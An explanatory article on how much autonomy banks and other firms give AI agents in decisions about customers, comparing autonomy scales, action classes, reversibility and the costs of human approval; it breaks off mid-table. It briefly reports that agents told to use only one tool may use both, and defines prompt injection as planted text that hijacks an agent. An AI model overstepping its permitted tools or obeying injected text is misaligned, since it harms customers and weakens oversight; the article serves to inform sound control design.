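# How much autonomy to give AI systems in decisions about customers

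## What does autonomy mean in customer service and banking?

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step. Companies use AI systems to answer customers' questions, change customers' accounts and help make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. For each use, someone must choose how much the system may do alone. A mistaken payment or a wrongly refused loan may harm a customer far more than a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and may take months to correct. Banks are the best case to study because their decisions, limits and rules are better documented than those of most companies that deal with the public.

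Suppose a British bank puts an AI assistant in its app, and one customer makes five ordinary requests over a few months. The requests fall into different action classes, which are groups of actions with similar consequences.

| Request | What carrying it out involves | Action class |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a £35 fee | Reading the account and the fee terms, then writing an answer | Reading and drafting |
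| Refund the fee | Crediting the account with the bank's own money | Moving funds |
| Block a card after a suspicious payment | Changing the card's status in the bank's systems | Writing to records |
| Send £8,000 to a new payee | Paying the customer's money to somebody the customer has never paid before | Moving funds |
| Decide a loan application | Judging the applicant and recording a yes or a no | Deciding about a person |

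All five look much alike to the customer, who types a sentence and gets a reply, but quite different kinds of software may produce that reply.

### Rule-based programs, scoring models, chatbots and AI agents

A rule-based program follows conditions that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, it might charge a £35 overdraft fee whenever a balance falls below zero. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone who has the rules can work out why the program charged the fee.

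A scoring model estimates how likely some event is, such as a borrower failing to repay or a payment turning out to be fraudulent. Developers fit the model to records of past customers rather than writing its rules by hand. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field for the American non-profit FinRegLab, describes such models as generally static between updates and confined to narrow tasks, with the same inputs producing the same outputs. A score has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. If the score directly triggers an approval or refusal, with no meaningful human involvement, the bank has automated the decision, even without a chatbot or agent. Much of the autonomy in banking is of this older kind.

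Older chatbots reply to written messages by picking from scripted answers. Newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text. The model composes its answer by sampling from probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers. It can also make false statements. Partly for that reason, Quick and colleagues report, many financial firms first deployed language models as "copilots", which draft or suggest while an employee takes the final action.

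An AI agent works towards a goal by calling software tools, which are functions that let it do things like read a record or make a payment, so it can change things as well as produce text. If the customer wants the £35 back, a chatbot can explain how to ask for a refund. An agent might look up the charge, check it against the bank's refund policy, call the refund function and write to the customer, working out the order of these steps as it goes. Starling, a British app-based bank, has moved from a chatbot towards an agent. In June 2025 it let customers ask questions about their own spending data in ordinary language, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). Starling Assistant, which the bank began to roll out on 20 March 2026, can also set up savings goals with automatic transfers and organise bill payments, according to The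 Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK* (2026).

Real systems mix these kinds. An agent handling a loan application may talk to the applicant through a language model, get a risk score from a conventional scoring model, and then apply a fixed rule about income. The agent runs the process, but the scoring model and the rule may determine the outcome, so calling the whole system "agentic" doesn't explain which part makes the decision.

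*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of "agent" and points out that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Quick and colleagues observe that financial firms sometimes apply the term even to copilots and advice chatbots that cannot take any action for the user. A reader who sees it in a bank's announcement should therefore ask what the system can change.

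### The bank's agent and the customer's agent

Starling Assistant belongs to the bank, which chose its tools and can withdraw them. A customer's agent is an AI agent that acts for the customer and that the bank does not run. It might be a general-purpose assistant that the customer has asked to pay a bill or look for a better savings rate. If it logs in with the customer's credentials, it can in principle do whatever the customer can, unless the bank recognises and stops it.

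Banks have already detected such agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give certain data-sharing providers limited, read-only access. The £8,000 payment therefore raises different questions when the customer's own agent tries to make it than when the bank's assistant does.

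### Capability, permission and autonomy

People who argue about how far to trust an AI system with customers often don't distinguish between what it can do, what it is allowed to do and how far it acts without a person. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) similarly argues that an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision, and that a bank must also settle the limits of delegation, the consequence of errors and who can intervene.

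The clearest published version of the distinction comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. In January 2026 it issued guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, which it updated on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions it can take, including the transactions it can execute. That range depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on them. The framework defines autonomy as the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and the level of human involvement.

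Autonomy and action-space can vary separately. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, so it has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only if a person approves each step, so it has a larger action-space and less autonomy. Similarly, a bank's assistant might search a year of statements for odd charges on its own initiative but be unable to move money. Another might prepare £8,000 payments for a clerk to release, which gives it access to a much more dangerous action but hardly any freedom in using it.

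IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space, but it helps to distinguish the two in decisions about customers. Capability is what the system could do if it had the means. For example, a language model may be able to compose a valid payment instruction even though the bank has never connected it to the payment system. Permitted actions are what the bank has both equipped and allowed the system to do. More worryingly, a bank can connect an assistant to loan approvals even if the assistant is bad at judging loans.

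A written instruction is a weak way to limit what a system does. *Agentic slowdown* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports a warning from Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at the Singaporean bank DBS, that a model told to use only one of two available tools will probably use both. It also quotes Brij Kishore Pandey, an engineer at Wells Fargo, who calls an order to use only approved systems an instruction, whereas "a blocked network route is a control". IMDA likewise prefers access controls that make a tool unavailable to prompts that tell the agent not to use it. The problem is most acute with agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Such an agent can make payments without a dedicated payment tool if the screen shows a "send" button and the login allows payments.

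Autonomy depends on at least two things, how much choice an agent has about what to do next and whether it can act without human oversight. An agent may follow a detailed procedure unsupervised, with little choice, or plan its own steps but need approval for each one. Published scales of autonomy weigh these factors differently.

There are three common ways to involve people, and the £35 refund can illustrate each. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before an action takes effect, so the assistant prepares the refund and a member of staff releases it. Under supervision by exception, or "human on the loop", the assistant makes the refund itself and a person steps in only after an alert, perhaps because one account has received four refunds in a month. Under escalation, the AI system hands the case to a person, for example when the customer says that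 the fee followed a bereavement and the assistant has no policy for that. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and accepts that continuous oversight of everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can make approval ineffective.

### What banks give to AI in 2026

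Banks have adopted AI agents widely but given them little autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth industry survey it has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The answers were self-reported, and about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire.

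The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making. That figure is a share of uses and the later one is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show whether the level of autonomy has changed. The 2024 survey also found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of uses, so a fair amount of decision-making was already automated before agents became common.

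International figures show a similar pattern. The research company Evident tracks public announcements by 50 large banks. Its founders, Mousavizadeh and Ayles, count more than half of the 50 as having at least one agent in production by the middle of 2026. But the share of newly launched tools that were agentic fell from 30% in the first quarter to 17% in the second. Mousavizadeh and Ayles attribute the fall largely to ambition, since banks are now trying to automate whole processes, which takes longer. The tools banks have released are more modest, and Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) reports that the technology is spreading to more banks "rather than into more ambitious territory".

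Of the five requests, banks most readily let AI explain the fee. Customer engagement was the most common new use of generative AI in Evident's count for the second quarter, and Starling Assistant analyses a customer's transaction history on request. Some banks keep an employee between the AI and the customer. Bank of America's EricaAssist works alongside customer service staff, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026).

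There is less evidence for the refund. The nearest case is the disputes process at CommBank in Australia, which Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven* names as a notable early agent in live use. The article's main example, Capital One's Chat Concierge, compares vehicles, estimates trade-in prices and schedules test drives on car dealers' websites. These are real actions, but a test drive booked by mistake is easy to cancel.

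Quick and colleagues note that predictive models have screened transactions for fraud for decades. In the case of the blocked card, a scoring model may well be the first to flag the suspicious payment, before the customer has opened the app.

Banks are more cautious about the £8,000 payment. Starling's assistant arranges transfers and bills, but at the customer's request and for routine purposes. Albu reports that Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account, although the bank was referring to customers' agents, not its own.

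In lending, AI does much of the work around the credit decision, and scoring models have long contributed to the decision itself. Evident lists end-to-end credit automation at Danske Bank among the announcements of the second quarter. By contrast, agents at Bank of Singapore, a private bank, draft memos on the source of a client's wealth but make no credit decisions, according to IMDA. Faraz Shafiq, who heads AI products at Wells Fargo, has given a practical reason for going slowly. The bank's mortgage process has roughly 1,100 steps, and he wants to break it into tasks whose results are easy to verify. The decision to lend is hard to verify because a borrower may default five years after the bank approves the loan.

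It is unclear how "agentic" any of this makes a bank. In *An agentic bank?*, published by the trade journal Risk.net in October, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating claims of AI adoption with caution because there is no clear definition and no clear way to measure the return on the investment. Evident's own figures give some support to that view, since only 27% of the new uses in the second quarter came with a disclosed outcome, down from 41% in the first. The British figure of 80% may need the same caution, depending on how each firm understood the question. A firm could have answered yes whether its "agent" drafts replies for staff to send or pays customers' bills.

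## How are degrees of autonomy described?

A bank that says it uses agents could be more exact by stating where each one falls on a scale of autonomy. Researchers have proposed such scales since the 1970s, and several more have appeared since 2025 for systems built on language models. Some scales rank the ways a person and a computer can share a decision, while others rank the user's remaining role. A recent scale for financial firms also covers who or what takes over when an agent gets stuck.

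### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators control a vehicle's mechanical arms and sensors from a distance and how much of that work a computer could do. It distinguished ten levels. Later writers usually quote the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is roughly as follows.

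| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
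| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The £35 refund could be handled at almost any of these levels. At level 4 the assistant suggests a refund and a clerk makes it. Level 5 is human approval, because the assistant pays only if the clerk agrees. At level 6 the refund might go through at noon unless a clerk stops it. From level 7 upwards the assistant pays first, and the levels differ mainly in what the clerk learns afterwards. Supervision by exception ranks surprisingly high, because if software picks which refunds to show the clerk, the arrangement is close to level 9, even if every refund is tiny.

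The scale therefore combines a system's authority to act with the information it gives people about what happened. It also treats a task as one decision, although even a refund involves looking up information, judging it and changing a record. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

### Separate ratings for separate functions

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with the second problem by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. Each can have its own level of automation, from low to high. In a loan application, software might fetch the credit file and calculate a risk score on its own. A credit officer might then decide whether to lend, using the score as advice, and software might issue the letter and set up the account. Three of the four functions are highly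 automated, but the officer still makes the decision that matters most to the applicant.

The model can also be used to choose the levels. A designer first considers how a level would affect the people who work with the system, including their workload, whether they would stay aware of what is going on, and whether they might become complacent or lose skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost. Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. If an assistant wrongly refunds £35 in one refund request out of 100, the average loss is 35p per request. If it sends £8,000 to the wrong payee in one payment request out of 1,000, and the bank recovers nothing, the average loss is £8 per request, which is about 23 times as much even though the error is ten times rarer.

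Their main worked example was air traffic control. They recommended high automation of gathering and analysing information, provided the system proves reliable, but high automation of decisions only where the risk is low. Where the risk is higher, the computer should at most suggest an option (level 4 above). They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, such as a reactor fault that requires immediate shutdown. Time pressure also separates two of the five banking requests. The bank must approve or decline a card payment while the customer stands at the till, whereas a loan applicant can usually wait for an officer to look at the file.

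There is less reason to trust such models to predict how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance across twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. Bank staff may behave differently, but a bank that knows the level of automation in its lending process should not expect to predict from that how often its staff will catch a mistake.

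### Feng and colleagues' five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, L1 to L5, each named after the user's role. It illustrates them with a hypothetical user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

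At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for a summary or a search. Microsoft Copilot is one example. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent and can edit what it has done or take over at any point. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences, and the user may have to request changes instead of making them directly. At L4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it hits an obstacle, needs something like a password, or must get consent for a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

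Developers can choose among these levels without changing the agent's capabilities. The phrase "a human approves" can describe very different levels, since an L1 agent needs the user's command or approval before it does anything, while an L4 agent needs approval only for consequential actions. Someone has to define "consequential", and Feng and colleagues list reliable detection of such actions among the unsolved problems.

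Under one proposal, an outside body would issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and renew them when the agent gets a new tool or environment. An evaluator would find that level by first running the agent with no help, then adding approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability, because an agent that is bad at the task would end up at a lower level than a competent agent with identical controls.

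### Hsu and colleagues' tiers for financial firms

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the tiers most specific to banking. The paper is a working draft from September 2026, and its lead author, Mike Hsu, formerly ran the US agency that supervises national banks. The five tiers differ in what the agent does and in the fallback, meaning who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue.

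| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | None needed, because a person does the task | Drafts a summary of a company's earnings call, which an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's command | The person, continuously | Drafts one email about a fee change, which a relationship manager edits and sends |
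| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Gathers credit and income data and fills in a loan application, pausing before each write to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits, and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, when the agent asks | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trading, and escalates any that involve a restricted security |
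| T4 | Acts within limits without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, by moving to a tested safe state, after which a person hears about it | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under pre-set rules |

A safe state is a condition in which a failed system does as little damage as possible. For a card-fraud model, this might mean switching to a few simple fixed rules until engineers have repaired the model. The weak point at T3 is the handover to a person, who may be slow or may have lost track of the case. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that a well-built T4 system can be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable person behind it, even though the T4 system has more autonomy.

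An agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled", when the firm has not defined its limits, its fallback or its permitted actions. This status is separate from the five degrees of autonomy and means that no claim about the agent's reliability is possible. The firm must then define what is missing, suspend the agent's work or record that it accepts a high risk. An assistant that answers customers well could still be at U if the bank cannot establish which records the assistant can change. Banks with old systems may find it hard to list every tool an agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues advise close scrutiny of any agent whose owner cannot produce that list, whatever tier the owner claims.

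An agent's tier depends on how a firm has set it up, so two banks that buy the same product may have it at different tiers. The tier also depends on what staff do in practice. An agent configured for T2 counts as T3 if the approval log shows that staff accept everything by reflex.

### The loan and the card block on both scales

The table below shows where several versions of the loan decision and the card block fall on the two recent scales. For the loan, "user" provisionally means the credit officer who hands over the file.

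| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The customer tells the assistant to block a card, and it does so | L1 | T1 |
| An agent prepares the loan file and proposes a decision, and an officer approves each write | L4 | T2 |
| An agent decides clear loan applications and passes doubtful ones to an officer | L4 | T3 |
| A scoring model refuses the loan and nobody reviews the refusal | L5 | T4, or U if the bank has not set the limits and fallback |
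| A fraud model blocks the card before the customer has noticed anything | L5 | T4, or U if the bank has not set the limits and fallback |

The two scales agree at their lowest and highest levels. Both also distinguish a card block that a customer requests from one that a fraud model starts, although the effect on the card is the same.

The two scales rate the loan agent that needs an officer's approval differently. Hsu and colleagues' tiers put it in the middle because a person approves every material action. Feng and colleagues' user roles put it at L4, one step from the top, because the agent does the planning and the officer only gives or withholds consent. A bank that allowed lending agents no higher than the middle of the scale would permit this one under the tiers and forbid it under the user roles. L4 also includes the agent that decides the clear cases alone, so the user roles do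 not separate it from the agent that needs approval, a difference that may matter a great deal to an applicant. The tiers, in turn, do not distinguish an employee who can rewrite an agent's work from one who must ask the agent to change it.

A more basic problem is that it is unclear who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which describes a person who applies for a loan through the bank's app better than it describes the officer. The applicant cannot approve or edit the decision and can do little except withdraw the application, which resembles using the off-switch at L5. If the applicant is the user, the loan decision is at L5 even if an officer studies every page. Nobody asked the fraud model to block the card, so that decision may have no user at all. The user roles work well when a person delegates work to an agent, including when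 a customer uses their own agent, but the tiers are more useful when a bank decides something about a customer.

### Can a single number describe an assistant?

An assistant in a bank's app might explain fees at T0 and block cards on request at T1. It might prepare an £8,000 payment at T2, with the customer approving the payee and the amount, and refund fees of up to £50 at T3, passing larger refunds to staff. No single tier describes this assistant well. Calling it T3, after its most autonomous function, would suggest that it can send £8,000 without anyone's approval. Averaging the tiers would be meaningless because they only rank arrangements, and the step from T1 to T2 need not be the same size as the step from T2 to T3.

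Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes a six-level scale in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. He notes that one system might warrant Level 3 (acting alone within set boundaries) for some actions and Level 1 (a person approves each action) for others, and leaves open how to handle that without making the scale unwieldy. The level might also change from hour to hour. He suggests that an agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 if the firm detects an anomaly or a security incident.

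Levels also don't account for the stakes. Reavis points out that Level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions carries a very different risk from Level 3 autonomy over financial transactions. He would base controls on both the level and the type of action. Payments would need individual approval at Level 1, limits on each batch at Level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at Level 3. Agents at different levels can also be about equally risky. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so only once a user clicks "approve".

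Autonomy is only one way agents differ. Lassiter and Bent list four others: how an agent interacts with its environment, whether it learns, how it pursues goals and whether it stays consistent over time. An assistant that forgets mid-conversation which account the customer meant could do harm at any level of autonomy.

Some critics would give up levels altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a broader reference framework. The board saw autonomy as a capability or set of capabilities, and complained that designers often overlook how the operator and the machine will work together.

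Researchers have instead produced more scales, and their numbers do not match. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in agents that trade and pay, uses four levels for financial agents, numbered 0 to 3. The assistant that refunds up to £50 alone and passes larger refunds to staff is at Level 1 on that scale, Level 3 on Reavis's, T3 on Hsu and colleagues' and, if the employee is the user, L4 on Feng and colleagues'. If a bank tells its board that an agent is "level 3" without naming the scale, the board learns very little about how much the agent can do alone.

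The usual response to this confusion is to call for a single scale. Reavis cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering standards body. Regulators, carmakers and insurers all know that at Level 2 a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Banking has no equivalent, so supervisors struggle to compare firms or spot outliers, Hsu and colleagues argue. Even a single company can need a common scale. At BNY, an American bank, 20,000 employees are building agents, and a risk committee would find it hard to oversee those agents if each team described them in its own words. A common scale would also make surveys such as the Bank of England's more informative.

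Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with cars has a limit, because a car carries passengers from one place to another, while an agent may do almost anything its tools allow. They therefore describe an agent in four parts: its tier, the setting in which it works, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They add notes on matters such as reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the number of people an error could affect. An agent that handles problem payments might be at T2, with permission to read, analyse, draft and update internal records, but not to move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. This description is much more useful to a supervisor than "T2" alone, and it keeps the shared vocabulary.

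It is still unclear whether different people would apply the vocabulary the same way. If two banks describe the same loan agent differently, a supervisor cannot use the tiers to compare them. Firms also have an incentive to choose a flattering tier, and Hsu and colleagues would count any claim without evidence as U. They propose having separate reviewers classify the same example agents and measuring how often they agree.

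## Why is the same autonomy riskier in some decisions than in others?

An agent's autonomy mainly affects how likely a mistake is to happen and take effect. The harm it does depends on what the agent was doing, such as refunding a £35 fee or sending £8,000 to a new payee. IMDA treats risk as a function of both likelihood and impact, much as Parasuraman and colleagues multiplied the probability of an error by the harm it would do.

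### What raises likelihood and what raises impact

Singapore's framework lists nine factors, with a pair of contrasting examples for each.

| Factor | What it affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the use case | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
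| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Writing to it, or operating any screen |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Access to external systems | Both | Internal tools and trusted sources | The open web and outside services |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Using its own judgement at every step |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
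| Outside provider | Likelihood | Built in-house, with full visibility | Run by a vendor that discloses little |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

External access makes an agent's errors more likely, because an agent that reads the open web may encounter a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It also makes errors more harmful, because an agent that sends data to outside services can leak the data or disrupt those services.

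The entry on autonomy covers only the agent's freedom to choose its steps, which makes its behaviour less predictable. Human approval lowers the likelihood of harm because a reviewer stops some of the agent's mistakes before they take effect, even though the agent makes just as many.

Autonomy can also increase the impact of a mistake. Agents work fast, and IMDA warns that one early mistake can spread through later steps. If an unsupervised assistant misreads the refund policy, it may pay several hundred wrong refunds within a few hours. A clerk who had to approve each refund might have noticed the problem within the first ten.

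IMDA doesn't weight the factors, so a bank has to decide how much each one matters. In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells office automation software, did this by scoring every type of request to its own IT helpdesk on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible, and the company's AI agent handles these without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

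Dayos therefore assessed the action first and used the result to decide how much autonomy to allow. A bank could copy this procedure, but it would need to be careful about which actions it treats as reversible. For example, staff can reset a password again in a minute, but if an agent has reset it for an impostor, the impostor may already have emptied the account.

### What it takes to undo an action

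*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or system responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

The £8,000 payment usually fails two of these conditions. The bank knows what the balance was, but once the money has reached another bank, it needs that bank's cooperation to get the money back, and the recipient may have spent it. A card block is easier to reverse because the bank can lift it alone, although the card has already been declined in the shop. The bank can reopen a refused loan application, but the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house they wanted to buy.

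Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state may be a mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved version also erased changes someone else had made in the meantime. Similarly, a bank that restored yesterday's account record to remove one bad payment would erase today's deposits.

When the bank can't restore things exactly as they were, it may be able to compensate for the change, for example by returning a wrongly charged £35 fee. But Waghmare and Sufi caution that the action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. The missing £35 might cause the customer's rent payment to fail.

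Reversibility is therefore better described as a cost than as a yes or no. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget *k* if later actions can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*. A shopping agent may safely add an item to a basket, because removing it costs almost nothing, but may need approval to place an order that would be expensive to return. The paper also defines a weaker, more optimistic version that counts only the lowest-cost route that succeeds. For a misdirected payment, that would be an honest recipient sending the money straight back. An agent that can undo an action only with such luck should ask a person before taking it.

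### The twelve action classes

The tiers of Hsu and colleagues cover autonomy. For permitted actions they propose twelve classes, ordered roughly by reversibility and consequence.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Look up transactions, search a policy | Nothing to reverse |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Calculate a score, run a simulation | Nothing to reverse |
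| A3 Draft for a person | Write a draft email or memo | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate a case | Full |
| A5 Write to internal records | Add a case note, update a customer's details | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish something | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partial |
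| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create other agents or give them credentials | Amplifies risk |

The last two classes amplify risk because they let agents do more afterwards. Agents can also combine their permissions. For example, if one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, they can move money that none of them could move alone.

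Some of the five banking requests don't fit the classes well. The £35 refund and the £8,000 payment both belong to A9, so the class doesn't distinguish between small and large amounts. Explaining a fee looks like A1, but if the assistant sends its answer straight to the customer, it is also communicating externally, which is hard to reverse. Decisions about a person have no class of their own. A bank might record a loan refusal as closing a case (A6) and the letter as A7, but neither class accounts for the refusal's effect on the applicant.

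Hsu and colleagues use the classes to argue that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A scale of autonomy would rank the read-only agent as the higher risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in every 1,000 payments the assistant prepares are wrong, and that the clerk who approves them catches 70% of the errors. Then 1.5 wrong payments in every 1,000 still go out. Each one costs £5,615 on average, because the bank recovers only 30% of the £8,000 and spends £15 trying, so the expected loss is about £8.42 per payment prepared. Suppose also that the read-only agent gives bank staff a wrong answer 2% of the time, and that each wrong answer costs £10 to correct. The expected loss is then 20p per answer, about a fortieth as much.

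The claim is therefore very plausible for a single action. It is less certain for a whole system, because people ask questions much more often than they pay new payees. On these figures, the read-only agent would do more total harm if it answered more than 42 questions for every payment the assistant prepared. It would be riskier than the assistant even per action if each wrong answer cost more than about £420.

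Hsu and colleagues caution that access to sensitive data can significantly raise the risk of a read-only agent, and that their classification of reading as having nothing to reverse leaves aside leaks and theft through security flaws. This exception is large in a bank, where almost everything worth reading is confidential and nobody can undo a disclosure. To address this risk, Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks whether an agent has read data in a session. If it has, any later action that could send data out is classed as least reversible, unless the operator has approved every destination in advance.

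### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of the matter, suggests that AI agents rarely take actions that can't be undone. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from businesses and developers that build on the company's models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

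These figures are reassuring about agents in general but provide little evidence about banks. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and finance for no more than a few per cent. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data or tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. Their checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Starling released its assistant.

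Counting calls also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are. If an agent makes 19 calls per task to read an account and check a policy, and then one call to pay, only 5% of its calls are irreversible, even though every task ends with one. Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that agents making many calls in a row, as in software work, weigh more heavily in the sample.

Claude also rated the calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the ratings support the caveat about sensitive data. A group of calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while a group that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The exact numbers deserve little weight, particularly because the trades may not have been real, but Claude evidently judged that reading medical records can be riskier than trading cryptocurrency.

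The tools available to agents are less benign than the calls agents make. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They judged that 62.1% change nothing and put 21.5% in the least reversible of their five classes. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in that class. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, only 75 tools kept their draft rating and 67 were rated less reversible. Many of the differences concerned whether an outsider might see the change and who could undo it.

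Irreversible actions may also become more common as agents do more. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK's AI Security Institute. Using downloads to estimate use, Stein found that the share of tools that act on the outside world, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area where the stakes may be high.

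### When is human approval worth its cost?

Approval takes staff time and delays the customer, so it pays only where it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose an agent makes an error in a share *p* of cases, a reviewer catches a share *q* of those errors, and each error does harm worth *H* on average. Review then prevents *p* × *q* × *H* of harm per case. If the review costs *h* and the delay costs *w*, approval pays when

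*p* × *q* × *H* > *h* + *w*

The table applies this rule to four actions. All its figures are invented, and the error rates are higher than those in the earlier illustration of risk.

| Action | *p* | *q* | *H* | Harm prevented | Cost of approval | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a £35 fee | 2% | 70% | £35 | £0.49 | £3 | No |
| Block a card | 30% | 70% | £15 | £3.15 | £73 | No |
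| Send £8,000 to a new payee | 0.5% | 70% | £5,615 | £19.65 | £4 | Yes |
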